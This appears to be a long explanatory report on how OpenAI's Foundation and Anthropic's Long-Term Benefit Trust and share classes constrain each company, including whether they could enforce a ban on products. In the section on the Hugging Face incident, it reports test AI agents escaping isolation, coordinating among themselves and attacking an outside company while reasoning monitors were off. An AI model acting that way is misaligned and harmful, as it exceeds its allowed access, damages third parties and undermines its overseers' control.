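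The Foundation could fix this without anyone's permission. Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the staff, research access and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI has not published the agreement that covers these services, so the Foundation may already have fixed this privately.

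The overlap between the boards is harder to fix. In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says it chose this arrangement to avoid "fragmented governance". It makes disagreement between the boards less likely, which is a problem because one exists to supervise the other. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, but a director who approved a launch for the company would still have to judge the same launch for the Foundation.

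Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. In July, OpenAI appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to its board (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain reported that both banks are OpenAI customers and that six of the ten Foundation directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies.

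In 2025, the coalition also raised the possibility that, if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company, the Class N shares mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. In that case, the shares would entrench the company's management, even though they could also be used to lock in a mission.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. About a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

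OpenAI staff had earlier chances to stop it. Not For Private Gain assembled this sequence from the company's reports and press coverage:

- From 12 May: agents used an internal message board to communicate with one another.
- 27 June: OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- 4 July: the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it.
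- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack.

The monitors that OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

The mission-only duty covered any of these decisions that reached the company's board, because they concerned safety and security. It is not public whether the committee heard about the message board, the warning in June or the crashed server before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that by 11 September Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of its safety approach.

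If management never told the committee, the problem was missing information, much as when the nonprofit board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors get. But if executives don't tell those directors about a crashed server, he has no automatic right to hear about it either. Requiring engineers to report any escape attempt directly to the committee would help. If the committee did know and let the tests resume, better reporting would not have helped, and the Foundation would need different people or more expert staff.

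The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, and the models involved had not been released, so the incident does not prove that the committee is useless. The gap is still serious for a research-only lab, because its most dangerous systems would stay internal for years.

A few weeks later, in early September, OpenAI launched its Astra model. It had classed the model's cyber capabilities as critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which is the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain found that it had not done so when it classified Astra. Сизов reports that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, so it presumably allowed this one. The coalition has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee uses its authority.

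OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote in an essay that the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The article attributes the decision to the company and does not mention the committee. The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up speed for safety, but it does not show that the Foundation can make it do so.

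### The second director and the first annual report

By late October 2026, the Foundation had to have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and he joined the Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, accepts that his appointment met the condition and counts two nonprofit-only directors out of 11.

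OpenAI originally said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which would have reduced the overlap by one. Instead, it added a newcomer and kept all nine shared directors. On a board of 11, six votes make a majority, so Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four of those nine to remove anyone from the company's board, and those four might include directors facing removal.

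Christiano has at least shown that he will criticise the company he oversees. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He added that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations that study AI systems, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If these organisations report directly to the committee, the committee will depend less on what management chooses to pass on.

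The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The memorandum sets no date, but Not For Private Gain expected the first report around the anniversary in late October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September, and it is unclear whether it had done so by December. The coalition wanted the report to explain what the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident and how OpenAI interprets "safety and security". The memorandum requires neither, so OpenAI could satisfy it with a report about its grants and free products.

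### Whether the Class N rights would survive a listing

OpenAI aims to go public in 2027. The memorandum does not end the Class N rights when that happens, because they last as long as the Foundation holds the shares. If OpenAI wanted to list without them, the Foundation would have to agree and give California 21 days' notice.

The rights would therefore survive by default. It is unclear whether OpenAI intends to keep them, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will continue after a listing. Investment banks may press for simpler terms. The nine shared directors would then have to decide, on the charity's behalf, whether to give up its power over their own seats. If they gave it up, the attorneys general would have a strong reason to go to court, since control by the nonprofit was a central condition of their consent.

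A stock market listing would also shrink the Foundation's stake further, because OpenAI would sell new shares. Public investors would expect growth, and the Foundation would see how much each cautious decision lowered the share price.

### Could these powers enforce a ban on products?

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented research-only lab, had copied OpenAI's entire structure, including the foundation, Class N shares and safety committee. Its executives propose a paid tool that helps accountants check spreadsheets. The underlying model is weak, and every test shows that it is harmless.

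The safety committee could try to stop the launch even without a failed test, by arguing that a first product would draw Larkfield into commercial racing and make its later models less safe. The company would reply that this is a matter of business strategy, not safety. If the committee used the argument against every product, it would in effect run the company's commercial policy, and a court might well find that it had exceeded its authority. The committee would also have to win the argument again for each new product.

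Larkfield's foundation could block the tool more reliably by appointing directors who wanted to sell nothing, because PBC law would protect their decision to reject it. But the foundation could just as lawfully appoint directors who approved the tool, and no attorney general could then point to a broken rule. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware protect its mission, and its directors believe products can serve that mission.

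An agreement like OpenAI's would suit a product-free pledge much better if it contained the pledge itself. California's attorney general could then take Larkfield to court over a launch, and Larkfield could not cancel the agreement on its own. Getting an attorney general to sign would be difficult, though. OpenAI's nonprofit held charitable assets worth many billions of dollars, and it needed both attorneys general not to object to its restructuring. A startup that was never a charity has nothing comparable to offer.

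### The five questions for OpenAI since October 2025

1. Rule: the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security matters. No known rule forbids them to sell products.

2. Enforcer: the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and the Foundation can replace the company's directors. The attorneys general can sue. The public is not a party to the memorandum.

3. Amendment: the company cannot change its mission or materially weaken the Class N rights without the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to California's attorney general. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The memorandum itself ends only if both parties agree in writing.

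4. Information: the committee's chair sees what the company's board sees, and the attorneys general have regular meetings. What the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack is not public.

5. Remedy: the committee can stop a model before release, and the Foundation can dismiss directors. A court in San Francisco can enforce the memorandum, which sets no fixed penalty. A new product would not in itself trigger any of these.

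## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock-market filing

The seven former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 could choose any structure they liked, whereas OpenAI had to fit its governance around an existing charity. They gave the power to elect most of Anthropic's board to an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's powers are hard to remove, but they do not cover Anthropic's promises about when it will release or pause its models. Anthropic dropped the most important of those promises in February 2026.

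### How the trust works

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. The company redesigned the committee in the meantime. After a 2023 funding round, it amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T shares, which only the trust holds. Anthropic described the arrangement publicly that September.

Class T shares carry the right to elect and remove directors but almost no claim on profits. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust's design as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would elect one of the five directors at first, then two, and finally three. The certificate set the last step for the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Anthropic raised the money quickly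 enough to bring the date forward to November 2024.

The trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Its purpose mirrors the company's. The trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

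All five of the first trustees led other organisations, so they depended on Anthropic to tell them what it was doing. The company must notify the trust before certain major actions. The trustees can also request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but Anthropic may refuse to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The confidentiality exception would be a problem at a lab that had promised to release nothing, because the trustees would need to see any confidential deal with a customer.

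Anthropic did not intend the trust to keep it out of the market. It argued in 2023 that good safety research depends on building frontier models, the most advanced of their time, and that commercial success helps pay for them. It expected the trustees to focus on extreme events, for example by giving management a reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, and did not expect them to intervene in its "ordinary commercial strategy". Trustees who insisted that Anthropic sell nothing might breach the trust, since its purpose includes profit.

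The directors the trust elects also owe duties to shareholders. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that this was one reason Anthropic could not repeat OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. He may have overstated the legal obstacle. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), and the safe harbour for PBC directors would probably protect a majority of directors elected by the trust if they dismissed the chief executive on safety grounds after proper preparation. The staff could still threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

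### What it takes to change the trust's powers

The lawyers describe three ways to change the trust's powers. First, the trustees can agree on a change with the shareholders. Second, they could agree on one with the directors until the trust could elect a majority of the board. Third, a supermajority of shareholders can make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this third way a "failsafe", because the structure was an experiment and might have unforeseen faults. It said that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but gave no figures.

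Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, found the figures in 2024 by obtaining the certificate from the state of Delaware. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, shareholders could meet the requirement in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025. They could reach an overall percentage of the votes, or they could win separate votes among the founders, the holders of Series A preferred shares from an early funding round, and the holders of other voting preferred shares. The trust's own shares do not count towards either.

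Stein-Perlman could not tell who held how many votes. The table uses invented holdings in a company with 100 votes to show how the thresholds work.

| Group | Votes held | Votes needed until November 2025 | Votes needed since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 40 | More than 20 | 30 |
| Series A holders | 10 | More than 5 | 5 |
| Other voting preferred holders | 35 | More than 17.5 | 26.25 |
| Employees and other ordinary shareholders | 15 | None | None |
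| Total if the groups vote separately | 100 | Just over 42.5 | 61.25 |
| Total if all votes count together | 100 | 75 | 85 |

With these holdings, separate votes are the easier route. Until November 2025, holders of about 43% of the votes could have met the shareholder requirement if they had the right shares in each group. Meeting it now takes about 61%.

Nobody could have met the requirement without the founders in either period. The other shareholders have 60 votes in total, too few for either overall percentage, and one of the separate votes is always among the founders. If the seven founders hold equal numbers of shares, any three of them can now block both routes.

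Amazon and Google, which had invested a combined total of about $6 billion in Anthropic, had no voting shares, Israel told TIME. The trust was therefore well protected against outside investors acting alone, but less so against founders and investors acting together, which they might well do if the trust threatened the company's income.

Changing the trust's rights in the certificate also requires the votes of 75% of the board. On a board of five, that means four directors, including at least two of the three elected by the trust. If the same rule applied to the seven-member board that Anthropic had by spring 2026, a change would need six directors, including at least three of the trust's four. The trustees can remove the directors they elected, so with enough warning they could replace any who might support the change.

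From July 2024, Anthropic had to give the trust only five calendar days' notice before it sold or transferred shares with at least half of the total voting power. A series of smaller sales might shift control without triggering the notice. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he did not know how much that would cost the company.

### The unpublished trust agreement

The certificate governs the Class T shares, while a separate trust agreement governs the trustees who vote them. Anthropic had not published that agreement when Stein-Perlman set out his main objection in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The lawyers had written that the company could enforce the trust, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough of the company for long enough. Stein-Perlman did not know what this meant and feared that shareholders could overrule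 the trustees. He pointed out that the threat of being overruled might itself stop the trustees from doing anything shareholders disliked. He also took Anthropic's silence as a sign that the details would look bad.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post offered a more ordinary explanation for the enforcement clause. In a family trust, the grandchildren can sue a trustee who misuses their money. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to sue. On this reading, shareholders can act against trustees who depart from the trust's purpose, but they cannot give the trustees orders. Stein-Perlman later heard much the same from someone independent of Anthropic and welcomed it, although he had not verified it.

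The choice of enforcers still favours profit over safety, because shareholders have a financial reason to sue trustees who neglect profit and much less reason to sue trustees who neglect safety. The lawyers mention nobody outside the company and its shareholders who could sue trustees for neglecting safety. If Anthropic had used a charitable trust, a state attorney general would normally have had that role.

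Other commenters disputed the word "powerless". One argued that an institution can have real power within legal and political limits, as an American president does even though Congress can override her veto. Another suggested that Anthropic might be hiding strong terms to avoid alarming investors who remembered OpenAI's crisis. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic sometimes boasted about the trust's independence. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, told him he expected the company to publish more about its governance.

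The certificate eased some of these concerns. Stein-Perlman found no major problems in it, though he warned that he lacked the legal background to spot a hidden one. The trust agreement is harder to assess. According to Morley and colleagues, it has the same amendment procedure as the certificate, so the same shareholder thresholds may apply. But Delaware law requires a board vote to amend a certificate, but not to amend a private trust agreement. If shareholders could amend the agreement without the board, they could change who appoints the trustees without altering the Class T shares.

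Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Harvard law professor Jesse Fried sees the shareholders' override as the design's main strength. Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter call the override a "kill switch". Fried expects trustees to back off if investors strongly object, which leaves the trustees some influence but stops them from going too far. He contrasts this with OpenAI's board in 2023, which investors had no formal power to remove.

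Fried mainly wants the company to be workable for investors. His argument is a reason to doubt that the trust could protect a pledge to release no products, because investors would object to few things more strongly than a ban on sales. But the article's title is stronger than the 2024 certificate supports, because under those terms outside investors could have removed the trust's powers only if enough of the founders joined them.

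### Late appointments and empty seats

The trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board well before the 2027 deadline, but it was slow to use it.

| Trust's seat | Planned or available from | Director | Date of appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Autumn 2023 | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent | May 2024 |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 |
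| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, a former White House official (probably) | After Hastings and before Narasimhan |
| Fourth | Not in the 2024 schedule | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis | By early May 2026 |

Kreps was appointed about eight months later than planned. Hastings's appointment, reported in Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), came ten months after the trust could first fill a second seat. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. Liddell is almost certainly one of the trust's four appointees, because the remaining three directors are the co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

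The trust took up to a year and a half to use its right to appoint a majority of the board. Stein-Perlman asked in 2024 why the first appointment had taken so long and found no answer. The delays left the founders and investors with more influence over the board than they would have had under the 2024 schedule, but they do not show that management blocked anyone, since the trustees chose whom to appoint.

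The trust was also short of trustees for most of its first three years. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023. Paul Christiano left by April 2024 to work for the US government, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Anthropic later announced that Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, had become a trustee.

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and the departure of two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson. That left three trustees. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported that Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, became the fourth in July and that the company planned to add a fifth. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight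 body* reported that the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined on 21 October. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains.

No known public account describes the trust removing a director, blocking a release or openly opposing management. The trustees may have changed decisions in private. Fried told Gioino that the structure had not yet been tested, and that he would want to see it work for 10 or 15 years before he expected anyone to copy it.

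### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. From September 2023, the policy included something close to a conditional pledge to release no products. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time.

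The promise always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cases where another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

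Anthropic removed the pause promise in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for. The company kept its existing safeguards and turned some of its stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

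Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One critic replied in the comments that if Anthropic had always meant the promise to depend on other companies, it could have said so directly. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. But they had always doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest revision to a promise it would not keep.

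Under the formal procedure for changing the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, proposed changes, and the board approved them "in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust". An Anthropic spokesperson cited this procedure when the newsletter Obsolete challenged the company over an earlier change, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

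If Anthropic followed this procedure in February 2026, the directors approved the end of the pause promise after hearing from the trustees. The trustees' advice and the directors' votes are not public. The trust had only three members then, one of whom had joined the previous month. The directors it had appointed probably held no more than half the board seats, since Narasimhan's appointment seems to have come later. They may all have supported the change on its merits, so the episode does not prove that management overrode them.

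Removing the trust's power to elect directors would have taken a supermajority of shareholders and 75% of the board. That protection did not extend to the pause promise, which was in a company policy and not in the certificate of incorporation, so removing it took only a board decision and a consultation. If Larkfield AI, the invented research-only lab, copied Anthropic's trust and put its ban on products in a similar policy, its board could repeal the ban just as easily.

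The rewrite also gave the trust a new role in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company now publishes regularly to assess the dangers of its models and explain its decisions to proceed. If Anthropic decides to proceed partly because its models add little to the risk that other developers already create, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Version 3.2, from April 2026, lets the trust request outside reviews of these reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). These powers involve the trustees more directly in individual decisions than electing directors does, but they too depend on a policy that Anthropic can rewrite.

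### Claude in 2022 and the frontier

The closest Anthropic came to a product-free period was before the trust existed. In 2022 it had a working version of Claude, its AI model, but used it for internal research instead of releasing it. Claude became available to the public in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

The founders gave up a chance to be first in the market, so the delay is good evidence that they were willing to hold back a product. But no known rule required the delay, and they could end it whenever they chose. The delay is not evidence about whether the trust could have made them continue holding the product back.

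Some early supporters also understood that Anthropic would avoid releasing models more capable than those already available. Others deny that it promised this. The dispute grew after Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and claimed that the model outperformed its rivals. Such a private assurance is very hard to enforce, because the two sides may not agree on what was said.

Anthropic's public statements from 2023 do not support a strict version of the promise. In its post about the trust, the company said its safety research depended on frontier models. A month later, its lawyers wrote that it could lead on safety only if it also led in technical development and commercialisation. A supporter who read either statement had reason to expect Anthropic to compete at the frontier, whatever its founders had said in earlier conversations.

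### The five questions for Anthropic before the filing

1. Rule: the directors have the usual PBC balancing duty, and the trust's purpose includes the same balance. No known rule forbids Anthropic to release products.

2. Enforcer: the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and it has no known general power to stop a launch. The company and some long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement against the trustees. The public cannot.

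3. Amendment: under the certificate published in 2024, removing the trust's rights without its consent has since November 2025 taken either 85% of the votes or separate votes of the founders and two groups of preferred shareholders, plus 75% of the board. How shareholders can change the trust agreement is less clear. The stock-market filing of October 2026 gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so the balance between these groups may change.

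4. Information: the trustees receive notice of certain major actions and can ask for more, but Anthropic can withhold some of it. Whether it must tell them about a planned product is not public.

5. Remedy: the trust can replace directors, who can then replace the chief executive or cancel a launch. Breaking a promise about releases does not in itself trigger any known penalty or transfer of control.

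## Anthropic's share classes in its 2026 stock-market filing

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to elect most of the board, and the company's seven founders gained a fixed majority in almost every other shareholder vote. No known term of the new structure restricts what Anthropic may sell.

Anthropic describes its share structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The company amended the filing on 2 November, priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and began trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in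 Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### The five classes

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no vote on general matters | None |
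| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.

Anthropic's Class N shares let a large partner own part of the company without voting rights, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, which the OpenAI Foundation uses to appoint the board. If the partner sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares and gain votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic has also set aside 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly a twentieth of its stock, for a charitable vehicle called the Public Benefit Fund.

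### How one share carries 50.1% of the vote

Anthropic set the Class F share's voting power as a percentage of the total vote, so its number of votes changes with the number of other votes. If all the other shares have 1,000 votes on a shareholder proposal, Class F has about 1,004, which is 50.1% of the 2,004 total. An investor with 10% of the other votes has 100, or about 5% of the total. Even if every other share voted against the founders, Class F would win by about four votes.

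If Anthropic issued shares with another 1,000 votes, Class F would grow to about 2,008 votes. The founder of Larkfield AI, the fictional research-only lab, lost her power to block a repeal of the product ban when new investment diluted her stake. A share like this would have helped her.

The founders vote the share as a group through Founder LLC, whose seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each member has one vote and a majority normally decides, so any four can control the outcome, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

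If the founders cannot reach a majority, Class F generally follows the public vote. For example, suppose one founder has left and the other six split evenly over a proposal. If Class A shareholders vote 60% in favour and 40% against, Class F votes divide in the same proportions and the proposal passes. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, notes that this rule depends on a quorum and that some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a majority.

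The founders also have votes through their own Class A shares, which they can vote differently from their Class F shares. Figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares for the seven, including some stock options and share awards. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Those gifts would reduce the founders' wealth and their Class A votes, but not the 50.1%.

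### Who chooses the board

The trust's single Class T share elects four of the seven directors. Founder LLC's majority decides who fills the other three seats, unless the founders are deadlocked. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes, citing the filing, that the trust and the founders can therefore together choose every director. Public shareholders can vote on three seats but cannot outvote a united Founder LLC.

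The trust could still stop a product through the board. If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could ask their four directors, who hold four of the seven votes, to vote against it and replace any who refused. The founders could not reverse that decision with their 50.1%, because the board runs the business and shareholders do not ordinarily vote on product launches.

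But the trustees would have to find directors willing to take that step. According to Popular AI, the filing states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The directors would also need to know about the model in time. The current members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust appointed, and Chris Liddell, whom it probably appointed too. The Standard describes the committee's membership but does not mention any power to halt a release, which OpenAI's safety committee has.

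The founders also have some influence over how the board finds new members. The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so its nominating committee can include directors who aren't independent. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee, though the position does not let her choose the trust's directors.

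### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

The trust's majority matters much less if someone else can take it away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, also criticised OpenAI's restructuring under the name thezvi.

His reading fits what Anthropic has said about Class E. According to the filing's cover page, employees can vote only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections". Changes to the trust's powers would be an obvious candidate. Libnanews reports that Class T has its own conditions for amendment, which suggests that an ordinary majority, and so Class F alone, could not amend it.

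The size of the required vote is unconfirmed. It is not in Mowshowitz's summary or on the cover page, which refers readers to two later sections, "Our Governance Structure and Its Goals" and "Description of Capital Stock". The strength of the trust would depend on what share of the Class E votes the founders need, whether each employee has an equal vote, and whether the board must agree.

The board's role may matter most. If Anthropic followed the usual Delaware procedure, which begins with a board resolution, the founders and employees could not start the process without the support of at least one of the trust's four directors. If Anthropic had also kept its 2024 requirement of 75% board approval, they would need six of the seven directors, including at least three of the trust's.

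However, Delaware lets a certificate's terms depend on an outside event. Anthropic could have included a clause that ends the trust's powers as soon as the founders and employees vote for it, so the directors could not block the change. The trust agreement is another possible route, since shareholders may be able to amend it without the board.

The certificate that AI Lab Watch obtained in 2024 gave two ways to override the trust. The first required separate votes of the founders and two groups of preferred shareholders. That rule cannot have survived unchanged, because the new structure has only common shares, though employees may have taken the preferred shareholders' place. The second required 85% of all votes. If Anthropic kept that threshold and counted Class F towards it, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

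A minority of founders may also have lost the power to block an override. Under the old thresholds, any three of seven founders with equal holdings could block one. If Founder LLC now decides by simple majority, four founders can outvote the other three and commit the whole Class F share. But if changes to the trust require a higher vote inside Founder LLC, as they may, a minority could still protect the trust.

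Employees might not defend a trust that tried to stop a product. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had fired. Anthropic's employees also own shares whose value depends on sales, and most of them work for managers who answer to the founders. Some joined Anthropic because of its safety mission and might side with the trustees over a dangerous model, but they would have less reason to if the trustees wanted to ban all products, including harmless ones.

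### What happens when the founders leave

Class F shares last only while enough founders remain members of Founder LLC. If fewer than three are members for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment when the transition ends, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end Class F.

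If Founder LLC drops from three members to two on 1 January 2030 and nobody returns, the 90 days end on 1 April 2030 and the transition ends around 25 June 2031, almost 18 months after the departure. Before the departure, two of the three remaining founders could have controlled 50.1% of the vote. The rule therefore ends the founders' control only after the group has become very small.

Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders decide general matters and elect the directors the trust does not choose. The trust continues to elect most directors, because Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will then run Anthropic. The trust would be the most powerful body left, but it would still act through directors and leave strategy to them.

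The employees lose their special vote at the same time. If overriding the trust requires both founders and employees, they will no longer be able to do it, and the trust could become harder to overrule than it is today. Whether Class A shareholders then gain a similar power depends on the conditions for amending Class T.

Once Class F ends, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year to a three-year term. Many companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. If Class T had also ended, a buyer who wanted four of the seven seats would probably have to win two annual elections, since the largest group would have only three seats. Under the filing, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit terms if someone not committed to its mission gained control of Class T.

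### What the trust gained and lost

The trust already had its majority on the board before the stock-market filing.

| Matter | Before the listing | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust's seats | Four of seven | Four of seven |
| Other seats | Two founders and an investor | Founder LLC has the decisive vote |
| Effect of new shares on the founders' votes | Dilution | None on Class F's 50.1% |
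| Overriding the trust | 85% of votes, or separate votes by the founders and two preferred groups, plus 75% of the board | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading, by an unconfirmed vote |
| Outsiders' information | A certificate bought from Delaware and company statements | A prospectus and regular public reports |

The share classes protected the trust from pressure by stock-market investors. An activist fund that bought a third of the Class A shares because it wanted faster sales would have less than 17% of the general votes. It would have no say over the directors chosen by the trust, so it could not threaten to vote them off the board.

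The trust used to face a more divided group of shareholders. The founders needed investors' support to win some votes, and new funding rounds reduced the founders' influence. They now control general votes by themselves and may need only their own employees' support to change the trust. The trustees are better protected against investors but possibly less protected against management, which a pledge to release no products also has to restrain.

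Public disclosure helps with part of that problem. A listed American company must report changes to its certificate of incorporation and the arrival or departure of directors, usually within four business days. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, and no one reported it for fifteen months. Once listed, Anthropic could not lawfully leave such a change undisclosed for that long.

The SEC also requires a company to file its certificate and bylaws with the registration statement, so outsiders no longer have to order them from Delaware. It is unclear whether Anthropic also filed the trust agreement. AI Lab Watch's earlier doubts about the trust centred on the fact that this agreement was not public. If it remains private, the public can learn exactly what Class T does but not how independent its holder is.

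Disclosure rules are of limited help with a pledge about products. Anthropic must report its finances and changes in control, but it generally does not have to announce a model that is still in development. The trustees' advice to the board can also stay private.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic told investors in the filing that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders also had a practical reason to want special votes, since with one vote per share they could have lost control to outside investors soon after the listing. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive to take a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares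 for its founders before the IPO*.

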